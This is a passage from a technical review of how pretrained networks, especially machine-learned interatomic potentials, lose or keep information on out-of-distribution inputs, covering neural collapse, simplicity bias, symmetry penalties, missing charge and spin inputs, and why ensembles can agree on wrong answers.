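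These experiments used small images and few classes, and a follow-up found that both choices matter. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and 8,604 probes. For each of eight unfamiliar datasets, they divided the probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by the probe accuracy at the best layer. If the best layer reaches 60% and the last hidden layer 45%, the network retains 75% of its best accuracy. Several comparisons changed only one factor.

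| Change | Accuracy retained before | Accuracy retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips of the training images | 64% | 78% |
| Increasing a VGG network from 11 to 17 layers | 89% | 69% |
| Removing the early steps that shrink the image inside VGG networks | 65% | 84% |

When training images had higher resolution, accuracy on unfamiliar datasets also began to fall at a later layer. In one 17-layer network, the fall began at layer 9 with training images 32 pixels wide and at layer 13 with images 224 pixels wide.

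The number of classes had the largest effect on the share of accuracy retained. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, using 100 classes instead of ten greatly weakened the tunnel. Adding images per class made little difference. But the sets with more classes also contained more kinds of object, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of finer labels from that of more varied pictures. Training on the same images with coarse labels and then with fine ones would separate the two.

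Of the 64 networks, 39 retained less than 80% of their accuracy and only four retained 95% or more. Among eight widely used models trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet collection, most had no tunnel, and two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one. The effect is therefore common in small experiments but not a general property of deep networks.

The two studies also differ on what the tunnel layers learn. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Replacing the first task's tunnel with the second's hardly changed accuracy on the first five classes (92.0% and 92.5%). When Harun and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 64% to 38%. The tunnel layers evidently do more than compress when there are more classes to separate.

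### Neural collapse

The compression can continue until all examples of a class have nearly the same embedding. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It appears late in training, when the network already classifies almost all its training examples correctly. The average embeddings of the classes also become equally distant from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle if there are three classes. The output weights line up with these averages, so the network in effect chooses the class whose average is nearest.

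With *C* classes, a fully collapsed representation uses only *C* − 1 dimensions. It separates the training classes very well, but if "dog" is one class, every image of a dog has the same embedding, whatever the dog's breed or posture.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure how far two classes have collapsed by comparing the spread within them to the distance between them:

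*V* = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2 ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖²),

where Var₁ and Var₂ are the variances of the embeddings in each class and *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the class averages. If both variances are 4 and the averages are 10 apart, *V* is 8/200 = 0.04. Full collapse gives 0.

Collapse makes unfamiliar images easier to detect but new classes harder to tell apart. A network can detect an unfamiliar image if it lands outside the tight clusters of familiar classes. To tell two new classes apart, the network must put them in different places, which requires features that collapse may have removed. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) reports this trade-off across the layers of a VGG17 network. Layers with more collapse were better at detection (correlation 0.77) and worse at separating new classes (−0.60).

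They then built networks with a separate part for each purpose. The main part, the encoder, has an extra training term that penalises embeddings for being too close to their nearest neighbours:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log (distance from embedding *n* to its nearest neighbour).

As two embeddings approach each other, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the penalty grows without limit, which prevents complete collapse. A projector follows the encoder, and its fixed weights encourage collapse because they have the same symmetric geometry as collapsed class averages. In the table, transfer error is the error of a classifier trained on the embeddings to recognise new classes. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Both are averages over eight datasets.

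| Network | Part tested | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | ordinary network | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| | encoder | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| | projector | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | ordinary network | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| | encoder | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| | projector | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | ordinary network | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| | encoder | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| | projector | 63.5% | 83.2% |

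The projector was better at detection and the encoder at transfer in all three networks, which supports the trade-off. But even the best projector accepted 65% of unfamiliar images, and only VGG17 improved much at transfer. That improvement depended on also replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which does not use statistics from other images. With batch normalisation, the VGG17 encoder had a transfer error of 52.0%, higher than the ordinary network's. Group normalisation reduced collapse, so the result fits the explanation, but it could also have affected transfer in other ways.

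### When compression helps

Galanti and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion about transfer. They proved that if a network trains on many classes with many examples of each, collapse extends to new images and new classes. A few examples are then enough to learn a new class. For example, if all photographs of an unfamiliar bird species fall in one tight cluster, a single photograph shows roughly where the cluster is.

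The conflict mostly disappears when we distinguish collapse on the training classes from collapse on new ones. The trade-off that Harun and colleagues found concerns the training classes. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) reports that adding training classes made those classes collapse less but new classes collapse more, and that accuracy from five examples per class was good when the new classes had collapsed. In both lines of work, training on more classes helped transfer. A network can separate ten classes with nine directions but may need hundreds to separate 1,000, and with more directions, a new class is more likely to differ from the others along some of them.

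Galanti and colleagues assume in their proof that the new classes come from the same distribution as the training classes. A new bird species might satisfy this for a network trained on many kinds of animal, but an X-ray would not. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the subject, describes a related bound that relies on the same assumption. These results are evidence about new classes of a familiar kind, but provide little evidence about moving from crystals to organic molecules.

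Removing information can also improve accuracy on data that differs more from the training data. In *Low-Entropy Latent Variables Hurt Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Schoots and Cope (2023) trained 51 pairs of networks on CIFAR-10. In each pair, one network encoded an image as a string of bits, and the other used the bits to pick that image out of a set. Schoots and Cope then hid up to a quarter of the bits. Hiding the bits that varied least in training raised accuracy on handwritten digits by an average of 9.4 percentage points but lowered it on images of tissue by 2.0. Hiding the bits that varied most lowered accuracy on all three unfamiliar datasets, by 8 to 19 points. The results varied widely between networks, and hiding random bits also helped a little on average, so it is unclear why hiding bits helped.

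### Domain feature collapse

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the example of the photograph classifier as a theorem about networks whose training data all come from one domain, such as satellite images or microscope slides. The theorem divides an input *x* into domain features *x*_d, which show what kind of image it is, and class features *x*_y, which determine its label *y*, and assumes that the two are independent.

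The theorem uses mutual information, *I*(*a*; *b*), which measures in bits how much knowing *a* reveals about *b*. A representation *z* is sufficient if it keeps all the information in *x* about the label. It is minimal if it keeps as little else as possible. Yang and colleagues assume that training finds such a representation by minimising

*L* = *I*(*x*; *z*) − *β I*(*z*; *y*),

an objective known as the information bottleneck, in which *β* sets how much the label matters relative to compression. The theorem states that the resulting representation has *I*(*x*_d; *z*) = 0, so it contains no information about the domain features.

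The proof compares sufficient representations, which all have the same *I*(*z*; *y*), so their losses differ only through *I*(*x*; *z*). Because the network computes *z* from *x* without randomness, *I*(*x*; *z*) equals the entropy of *z*, the average number of bits needed to record it. Domain features are independent of the class, so encoding them takes extra bits. Suppose there are four equally common classes, and half the images in each class are bright and half are dark. A code for the class needs two bits, and a code for class and brightness needs three. Both predict the label perfectly, but the longer code has a loss one bit higher, so the representation that minimizes the loss excludes brightness.

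Real training does not minimise this objective. The usual classification loss rewards information about the label but has no term that penalises other information. Weight decay and neural collapse encourage compression but need not remove this other information completely. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. Independence is also doubtful, because the textures that distinguish one type of tissue from another could also distinguish tissue from handwriting.

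A more basic problem is that the loss measures information only over the training data. Suppose one unit outputs 0 for every photograph and 1 for every X-ray. In a training set of photographs the unit is constant, so it adds no entropy and a minimal representation can include it. The theorem still holds, since the unit carries no information about differences among photographs, but the network could use it to separate photographs from X-rays perfectly. The conclusion that a network will fail to distinguish a new domain therefore also requires the assumption that its units do not respond to features that were constant in training. As in the earlier polynomial example, the training data do not determine whether that assumption is true.

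Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 11 single-domain datasets. A ResNet-50 trained on images of colon tissue accepted an average of 53% of images from eight unrelated collections as familiar when it relied on its class probabilities. A score based on the distance from the same network's features to the class averages accepted only 12.5%. (The paper's abstract gives the 53% figure for handwritten digits, but the detailed results put digits at 38%.)

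Fano's inequality, which the paper uses to extend the theory to partial collapse, shows how much information must have survived. For two equally common domains and a detector with error rate *e*,

*I* ≥ 1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

The distance score wrongly rejected 5% of familiar images and wrongly accepted 12.5% of unfamiliar ones, so *e* is 8.75% and *I* is at least 0.57 bits out of a possible 1. The colon network's features therefore kept more than half of the information about whether an image came from the training domain. The 53% figure cannot show that they lost most of it, because a poor detector may fail to use information that the features contain.

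The evidence for partial loss is stronger. Yang and colleagues took DINOv2, an image model trained without labels on very varied pictures, and fine-tuned it separately on single-domain datasets. This made the model better at distinctions within the domain but worse at recognising images from other domains. Before fine-tuning, a method that compared nearest neighbours accepted just 0.9% of images from other domains as familiar. After fine-tuning, it accepted 25.4%. The error on new classes from the familiar domain fell from 79.7% to 61.9%.

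*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, makes the more modest claim that training weakens domain features without necessarily erasing them. On six of eight datasets, the effective rank of the embeddings was close to the number of classes. But in 38 of 40 ordinary networks, unfamiliar images still had more of their signal outside the main class directions than familiar images did.

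Low rank does not explain all the failures either. In the 2025 experiments, nearest-neighbour detection accepted 62% of unrelated images as familiar for the rock network, compared with 13% for the colon network, even though the effective rank for the rock dataset was about 62 times the number of classes. A rank that high should make other domains easy to detect. The rock images are unusually varied (one shows a marble countertop), so the range of familiar inputs may matter as much as the rank.

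In the 2026 study, the group also trained networks to predict the part of DINOv2's representation that does not separate the classes. This raised the effective rank in 39 of 40 cases and reduced the nearest-neighbour detection error by an average of 13 percentage points, without lowering classification accuracy. The networks could hold the extra information, but predicting the labels had not required it.

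### Fine-tuning atomistic models

In *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar remedy in chemistry. They started with DPA-3.1-3M, a potential trained on 31 datasets of materials and molecules, and adapted it to predict eight properties of the small molecules in QM9. For each property, the unfamiliar test molecules were those with rare values, such as an unusually large dipole moment. The table compares each method with a network of the same design trained from scratch.

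| Method | Improvement on familiar molecules | Improvement on unfamiliar molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| Freeze the network and train a new output part | −37% | 7.8% |
| Fine-tune on the property and on energies and forces together | 17.3% | 17.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning kept most of its benefit for familiar molecules but lost most of it for unfamiliar ones. For the dipole moment, it did 8.7% worse on unfamiliar molecules than training from scratch. Fine-tuning on both tasks almost closed the gap. When Li and Walsh trained a potential on copper alone, keeping an output for its original task also preserved its representation of gold.

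Zhang and colleagues argue that the difference arises because ordinary fine-tuning damages the pretrained representation. Before fine-tuning, atoms formed clusters according to their element and number of bonds. Ordinary fine-tuning blurred these clusters, and a standard measure of their overlap rose to 6.2 times its original value, compared with 1.3 times when the network was trained on both tasks. In the network that predicts one electronic energy level, ordinary fine-tuning also moved the embeddings of unfamiliar molecules further from their original positions than those of familiar molecules, by a distance of 6.54 compared with 3.75. With both tasks, the distances were 1.97 for unfamiliar molecules and 1.49 for familiar ones.

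Blurred clusters do not prove that information is gone, because a new property may require a different grouping of atoms. The frozen network's representation did not change, yet it performed only slightly better than the fine-tuned network on unfamiliar molecules, so preserving the old representation is not enough to perform well on them.

Another of the group's tests suggests that the second task itself helps. They trained a network on both tasks from random starting weights, so it had no pretrained representation to preserve. Across three electronic properties, its error on unfamiliar molecules was 10.6% higher than the full method's, while the error from ordinary fine-tuning was about 20% higher. Predicting energies and forces seems to make the network encode features that the property labels alone do not require. The extra data must also be relevant. Replacing the organic molecules in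 the second task with inorganic materials raised the error on unfamiliar molecules by 20.3%, which removed the benefit.

The potentials in the MIT study could have lost information in a similar way, since features that matter only in large organic molecules were of little use for those trained on inorganic crystals. Because these potentials were trained on similar structures to predict the same quantities, they may also have left out the same features, which would make their representations of molecules both similar and uninformative. But they may have discarded less than a ten-class classifier does, because predicting the force on every atom requires far more detail. Stepurko and Laulainen's probes also recovered properties, such as the band gap, that the potentials never had to predict.

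The MIT group found that the potentials' representations of unfamiliar molecules clustered by architecture. This explanation also implies that potentials with the same training data should represent those molecules most similarly, so the features a potential keeps must depend on more than what the training task required.

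## How inductive bias shapes the code for unfamiliar inputs

A model's design affects which features it learns and how it extends them to new inputs. For example, suppose three learners fit *y* = *x*² closely on training points between −1 and 1, and we then test them at *x* = 3, where the true answer is 9.

| Learner | Behaviour beyond the data | Answer at *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | continues in a straight line | about 5 |
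| Local kernel method | returns to a default | about 0 |
| Quadratic model | continues the quadratic | 9 |

At the edge of the training range, the ReLU network outputs 1 and has a slope of about 2, so two units further out it outputs about 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The kernel method predicts from nearby examples. If their influence follows a bell curve of width 0.5, the closest training point has a weight of only exp(−8) ≈ 0.0003 at that point, so the prediction is close to the default.

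Several ReLU networks with different starting weights would give similar answers. If their final slopes ranged from 1.9 to 2.1, their answers would range from 4.8 to 5.2, all about 4 too low.

Their representations would agree even more closely. Beyond the last point where a hidden unit switches on or off, every unit is either zero or a linear function of *x*. The embedding is then *f*(*x*) = *px* + *q*, where *p* and *q* are fixed vectors, and the centred kernel is

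*K̄*(*x*, *x*′) = ‖*p*‖² (*x* − *x̄*)(*x*′ − *x̄*),

where *x̄* is the average test input. Only the factor ‖*p*‖² differs between networks, so CKA is exactly 1 whatever function they learned. But the embeddings have lost nothing, since *x* is easy to recover from them and a new output layer could square it. These networks agree perfectly and have informative embeddings, but their predictions are wrong. With many inputs instead of one, networks could weight the inputs differently, and the agreement need not be perfect.

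### Matching the architecture to the task

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks generally extrapolate linearly. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions along directions leading away from the training data, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variance. Hein and colleagues' work implies that such networks eventually become linear, and Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. They also proved, for extremely wide two-layer networks, that the slope approaches a constant at a rate of 1/*t*, where *t* is the distance from the origin. The networks extrapolated linear functions well but failed on quadratics, cosines and square roots.

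The networks needed suitable training inputs to extrapolate even a linear function. They extrapolated it well when the training inputs lay in every direction from the origin, and much worse when one input coordinate stayed constant during training.

Changing the activation function changed which tasks the networks could extrapolate. A two-layer network that squares its hidden values extrapolated quadratics well, but a four-layer version did not. Squaring three times in a row produces a polynomial of degree eight, which is more flexible than a quadratic task requires.

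Xu and colleagues then applied the idea to graph networks, the family to which most interatomic potentials belong. One task was to find the shortest path through a network of roads. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates the distance *d* to each junction *u*:

*d*(*u*) = min over neighbours *v* of [*d*(*v*) + *w*(*v*, *u*)],

where *w* is the length of the road between them. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the trainable part has to learn only addition, which is linear and extends to longer roads. If the architecture adds up messages from the neighbours, the trainable part must learn to imitate a minimum, and the imitation fails outside the training range. On graphs like the training graphs, the choice made little difference. On unfamiliar graphs, taking the minimum greatly reduced the error.

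The input format can have the same effect. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues supplied each pair's mass and separation in the form that appears in Newton's law. This added no information, since the network could have calculated it from the positions and masses. But it improved predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances. A test on familiar inputs may therefore fail to reveal a bias that matters a great deal on unfamiliar ones.

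### The preference for simple features

Neural networks also tend to learn simple features first and may never use more complex ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that placed a handwritten digit next to a photograph. Every image in one class contained a zero and a car, and every image in the other contained a one and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks still separated the classes perfectly when the photographs were shuffled between test images, but did no better than chance when the digits were shuffled.

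A feature's simplicity can be measured by the number of straight pieces a classifier's boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. In one synthetic dataset, the simplest feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complex ones allowed 100%. The networks still relied only on the simplest. Combining several networks did not fix this, as we would expect if they all relied on the same feature. Models with this shared bias can therefore agree with one another while failing to use the same useful information.

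These tests measured which features affect the output, but the embedding may also contain features that don't. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites a study in which networks relied on misleading features but also encoded the useful ones. Retraining only the final layer was enough to recover the useful features.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested how much of the preference comes from architecture in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025). They built on *Neural Redshift* (2024), which linked the preference to the ReLU activation function. On similar combinations of digits and photographs, a ReLU network again used only the digits, and its accuracy from the photographs alone was 10%, no better than chance. The same type of network, trained on the same images with a different activation function, used the photographs much more.

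This is good evidence that architecture can determine which features a network uses. But the new activation function was tuned on separate images in which only the photograph predicted the class, so extra data influenced the design. With enough training, the network also went back to relying mainly on the simpler features.

The preference for simplicity is useful on some tasks. On ordinary image classification, Teney and colleagues could barely improve on ReLU. The gains were larger when networks had to predict a number, and the better networks had learned more complex functions. The numbers in that experiment were class labels, which can change abruptly between similar images. Interatomic potentials also predict a number, but energy changes smoothly as atoms move.

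*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of transformers, included a sequence-copying task. The researchers trained the weights on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and tuned the activation functions on sequences of up to 15. Models with the tuned functions copied sequences of 16 to 20 tokens better than models with the original functions, though still imperfectly. Functions tuned for one algorithmic task rarely helped on another and often made performance worse. On ordinary language, the gains were small but transferred well between datasets.

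The amount of training data also affects which features a network prefers. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe learning as a search for the shortest description of the training answers. The total length for a candidate model *p* is

*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*),

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits that describe the model, *N* is the number of examples and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A complex feature becomes worthwhile when

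*N* > (*L*_complex − *L*_simple) / (*D*_simple − *D*_complex).

If the simple feature takes 100 bits plus 0.5 bits per example, and the complex one takes 1,100 bits plus 0.1 bits per example, the switch to the complex feature comes at 1,000/0.4 = 2,500 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with misleading colours and small watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their experiments. With more data, networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape, which improved their predictions in new settings. With still more data, they began to use the watermarks, which helped only in the training settings. This could explain why Li and colleagues found that more training data sometimes increased errors on compounds containing an element missing from the training data, although nobody has shown that the same mechanism is responsible.

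By this formula, there is never a reason for a potential trained on crystals to encode features that matter only in large organic molecules, because they leave *D* unchanged and the denominator is zero. The potential may still learn such features if learning the ones needed for crystals automatically produces them.

### The preference for few directions

Deep networks also tend to use few directions in their representations, a result that *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* attributes to several groups, including Huh and colleagues. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a simplified model with 16 classes. As depth increased, the effective rank of the outputs fell from 15, the value for full neural collapse, toward 4. Four yes-or-no directions can give 16 classes different codes, since 2⁴ = 16, but they can encode little else.

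The bias towards low rank also depends on the starting weights, since larger ones led to a higher rank in the same model. Boix-Adsera (2025) proved in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* that residual networks, whose layers add to their input instead of replacing it, still favour low-rank solutions under certain conditions.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, found that features cluster around a few directions early in training, regardless of the network's width. For one class of datasets, they proved that the simplicity bias grows stronger later in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to unfamiliar data, and their experiments on images support this.

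A low-rank bias could cause potentials to discard details that matter only in molecules, although the MIT group's molecular embeddings did not have a lower intrinsic dimension than its crystal embeddings.

### Symmetry built in and symmetry trained

A network that receives only the distances between atoms cannot respond to rotation, because rotating a molecule leaves every distance unchanged. This holds for all molecules, however unfamiliar. The same bias also removes information by design, because mirror-image molecules have the same distances and must therefore get the same embedding. This loss does not matter for predicting energy, which is the same for both, but the embedding cannot predict which way each molecule rotates polarised light.

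Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025), in *Orb-v3*, encourage symmetry during training instead. Their penalty, equigrad, measures how quickly the predicted energy *E* changes as a structure starts to rotate:

Δ = ∂*E*(*rR*, *hR*) / ∂*G* at *G* = 0, with *R* = exp(*G* − *G*ᵀ),

where *r* holds the atomic positions, *h* describes the repeating cell of a crystal and the matrix *G* generates the rotation *R*. A perfectly invariant model has Δ = 0, and training penalises larger values.

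The equigrad penalty made predicted energies about five times more stable under rotation on 103 crystals. It also reduced the error added by a faster method of calculating thermal conductivity, which assumes the model is symmetric. That method raised the error from 0.222 to 0.868 without the penalty, but only from 0.232 to 0.365 with it. For MACE, whose symmetry is exact, the error was 0.412 with or without the faster method.

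Edamadaka and colleagues found a matching difference in representations. On the small molecules of QM9, the Orb V3 models trained with equigrad aligned strongly with MACE and EqV2, while the variants without it aligned weakly. They conclude that a suitable penalty can reproduce the benefits of built-in symmetry with less computation.

The two groups of Orb models also differ in how they calculate forces. The models with equigrad are conservative, which means they derive each force from how the energy changes when an atom moves. The others are direct and predict forces as a separate output. A direct model must encode the direction of each force, so its atoms' embeddings have to change when the molecule rotates, while a conservative model can leave orientation out of its final embedding. This difference could reduce the direct models' alignment with MACE even if equigrad had no effect. Rhodes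 and colleagues trained conservative models both with and without equigrad, so comparing their alignment with MACE would isolate the effect of the equigrad penalty.

### The bitter lesson and its limits

Edamadaka and colleagues connect the Orb result to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Other results from Rhodes and colleagues partly support this reading. Among models trained on OMat24, a direct Orb model without either constraint predicted crystals' highest vibration frequencies with an average error of 10 K (frequencies expressed as temperatures), compared with 17 K for MACE. But it was less accurate on resistance to shear, with an error of 14 GPa, compared with 9 GPa for MACE. The conservative Orb model with equigrad matched or beat both models on these tests.

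But equigrad is also an inductive bias, based on the same physics as a symmetric architecture. The comparison shows that a training penalty can supply this knowledge of physics, but not that scale makes it unnecessary. Rhodes and colleagues also say that architectural constraints can be relaxed only with enough high-quality data, and they count about 55 million suitable structures in OMat24. On a smaller dataset, their direct models overfitted the forces. They solved this by training those models on a conservative model's predictions, which passed on some of the benefit of that model's constraint.

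Built-in symmetry should also have a larger advantage on less familiar inputs. The penalty acts only on training structures, so the model may not treat two orientations of a large organic molecule alike. Testing the model on rotated copies of OMol25 molecules would show how well the learned symmetry holds for them.

A demonstration by Rhodes and colleagues suggests that a model with few constraints can handle very unfamiliar structures. A direct Orb model trained on inorganic materials simulated an enzyme in water, a system of more than 20,000 atoms, for over 700 picoseconds, and the enzyme stayed close to its known shape. However, a stable simulation can still have inaccurate energies. Orb V3 also has a fixed, built-in formula that makes atoms repel strongly at short distances, which may have helped keep the simulation stable.

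### Limited interaction range

Most potentials let an atom interact directly only with others inside a cutoff distance. Information can travel further in several steps, but only through atoms in between. For two sodium ions in empty space, each with a charge of +1, the repulsion energy in electronvolts is 14.4 divided by their distance in ångströms, or 2.06 eV at 7 Å and 1.20 eV at 12 Å. A potential with a 6 Å cutoff gives both arrangements the same embeddings and the same energy, so it misses the 0.86 eV difference. Another potential with the same cutoff would miss it in the same way.

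In a crystal, positive and negative charges alternate and their distant effects largely cancel, so ignoring interactions beyond a cutoff distance may do little harm. These effects may not cancel in a large charged molecule, so the same cutoff can suit the training materials but remove information from unfamiliar molecules.

Some Orb models also limit each atom to 20 neighbours. In copper, each atom has 12 nearest neighbours, six at the next distance, and 24 at the distance after that, about 4.4 Å. A limit of 20 includes the first 18 but only two of the next 24, although those 24 are equivalent. The table gives the thermal conductivity errors that Rhodes and colleagues report. MPA is their name for a combination of older materials datasets.

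| Orb V3 model | Training data | 20 neighbours | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | MPA | 0.457 | 0.210 |
| Conservative | OMat24 | 0.413 | 0.216 |
| Direct | MPA | 0.668 | 0.348 |
| Direct | OMat24 | 0.472 | 0.575 |

Removing the limit helped in three of the four cases. Rhodes and colleagues attribute the limit's harm mostly to small jumps in energy when an atom enters or leaves the list of neighbours, not to missing interactions. The models with and without the limit are otherwise closely matched, so a useful test of this bias would be to compare how well probes predict molecular energies from their embeddings of unfamiliar inputs.

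### Inputs the architecture cannot receive

An architecture most clearly loses information when its input leaves that information out. As *Learning charges and long-range interactions from energies and forces* (2024) explains, a standard potential uses only the elements and positions of the atoms, so two systems with the same atoms in the same positions but different total charges have identical features. The paper's remedy was to add the total charge to each atom's features.

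*Broadening the Scope of Neural Network Potentials* (2024) illustrates the problem with five pairs of molecular systems whose members differ in total charge. One dataset contained one member of each pair, and a second contained the other. A network without a charge input can learn either dataset alone. In the combined dataset, some inputs have two correct energies, but the network can give only one. Adding the total charge as an input resolves the conflict.

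Spin, which depends on how the electrons pair up, causes the same difficulty. The molecule CH₂ can have two unpaired electrons or none, and the energy differs between these states. According to *SpookyNet* (2021), a network without a spin input predicted a single energy surface that matched neither state. More training cannot solve this. If the true energies at some geometry are *a* and *b*, any single answer *e* satisfies

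|*e* − *a*| + |*e* − *b*| ≥ |*a* − *b*|,

so the average error over the two states is at least half the gap between them.

At least some of the materials potentials in the MIT study have this limitation. *UMA* (2025) describes charge and spin as additions to the inputs that eSEN handles. *Multi-fidelity Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Charged Point Defects* (2026) adds a charge input to MACE, with 64 learned numbers representing each of five possible charges. Rhodes and colleagues describe no charge or spin input for Orb V3.

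The missing inputs matter for OMol25, which has charges from −10 to +10 and up to 10 unpaired electrons, according to *OrbitAll* (2025). Removing an electron from benzene takes about 9 eV. A potential that does not take charge as an input predicts the same energy for benzene and its ion at the same geometry, so its average error over the two is at least 4.5 eV. As with isomers, the MIT group's correction for composition cannot reduce this error. Part of the potentials' poor performance on OMol25 could therefore come from missing inputs. Measuring the errors on neutral molecules without unpaired electrons would show how large that part is.

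But missing inputs probably don't explain why the potentials' representations agree. Suppose each of 100 million structures had a twin that differed only in charge. In a random sample of 50,000, only about 25 structures would have their twin in the sample too. So almost all the agreement must concern molecules with different atoms or geometries.

A missing input can also reduce accuracy on familiar structures. *Importance of Configurational Charge Ordering for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) compares three potentials trained with and without labels that distinguish +2 from +3 iron, using the same data on materials that contain both. The labels reduced training error for all three potentials, and final validation error for MACE and a related model, MACELES.

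Giving a model an input is still not enough if the training data cover few of that input's values. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) describes adding 40 million calculations to the dataset, including more charge and spin states. UMA models already received charge and spin as inputs, but the version trained on the larger dataset was notably better at predicting the energy needed to add or remove an electron.

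### Whether bias caused the loss

Because the potentials group by architecture, Edamadaka and colleagues infer that architectural bias dominates on unfamiliar inputs. The grouping is reasonable evidence that bias affects what information remains in the representations, but it does not show that bias caused the loss. In the *y* = *x*² example, the distinction is clearer if we also train the learners on a wider range and evaluate them again at *x* = 3.

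| Learner | Trained from −1 to 1 | Trained from −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | about 5 | about 9 |
| Quadratic model | 9 | 9 |

ReLU networks trained on narrow data give similar wrong answers, so they group together. Either wider data or a better-suited architecture would correct these answers, because the error depends on both the gap in the data and the unsuitable bias. The grouping doesn't show which would be easier to fix. However, if charge is missing from the inputs, no amount of data can replace it.

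Grouping by architecture also occurs on familiar inputs. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared four language models on ordinary words. Three of them read text in one direction, and in the middle layers CKA between these three was 0.16 to 0.42, although they came from different developers. CKA was at most 0.11 between these models and the fourth, FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. Neighbour overlap did not clearly separate the two groups, since it was 0.19 to 0.43 among the three models and 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5. FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective, so its architecture may not be responsible for the lower CKA.

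A controlled comparison would require training at least two architectures on both narrow and wide data, then probing their embeddings. Xu and colleagues come closest to this design, having varied both the architecture and the range of training graphs. They found that good extrapolation required both a suitable architecture and suitable data, which supports a joint cause, but they measured prediction errors and did not probe the embeddings. The activation-function experiment on digits and photographs shows that inductive bias alone can change which features affect a network's output, but it also does not show what the network's embeddings had lost.

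For potentials, existing models could supply most of what the design needs. The OMol25 paper lists versions of eSEN and MACE trained on an early release of that dataset, and the MIT study includes versions trained only on materials. A researcher could apply the probe test proposed earlier for OMol25 energies to all four. Using only neutral molecules without unpaired electrons would keep missing charge and spin inputs from affecting the result. The researcher would still need to match the models' sizes, and to test an untrained version of each architecture to see how much the probes can read before the model is trained.

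If both materials-only models scored poorly and both OMol25 models scored well, narrow training data would be the main cause of the loss, at least for these architectures. If one materials-only model scored much better than the other after training on the same crystals, the difference would come from inductive bias. High scores for all four would mean that the materials-only models had not lost the information.

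## Detecting when a representation has stopped being informative

Probing the four potentials would require correct energies for many molecules. People who apply a potential to a new material usually don't have these energies, so they need another way to tell when the model's embeddings are no longer useful. Many warning systems look for disagreement between models, but if all the models share the same low-information code, they may agree and trigger no warning.

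### When an ensemble agrees on a wrong answer

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Researchers use the spread of the models' predictions to estimate uncertainty. For example, if three models each predict an energy for three inputs, the spread of the three predictions for each input is the uncertainty estimate for that input.

| Input | Predictions | Spread (standard deviation) | True energy | Error of the average |
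|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.08 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Unfamiliar, with unrelated errors | 3, 6, 12 | 3.7 | 9 | 2 |
| Unfamiliar, with a shared error | 4.8, 5.0, 5.2 | 0.16 | 9 | 4 |

An alarm set to a spread of 0.5 catches the second input but misses the third, which has the largest error. For *M* models with predictions *fₘ*, average prediction *f̄* and true answer *y*,

(1/*M*) Σ (*fₘ* − *y*)² = (*f̄* − *y*)² + (1/*M*) Σ (*fₘ* − *f̄*)².

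The spread measures only the disagreement term of the average squared error. For the third input, the average squared error is 16.03, of which the models' shared error accounts for 16 and their disagreement for 0.03. Adding more models of the same kind would estimate the 0.03 more accurately but would not reveal the shared error.

*A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) also points out that nothing prevents all the members of an ensemble from making the same mistake. Potentials without a charge input, for example, must all give benzene and its ion the same energy.

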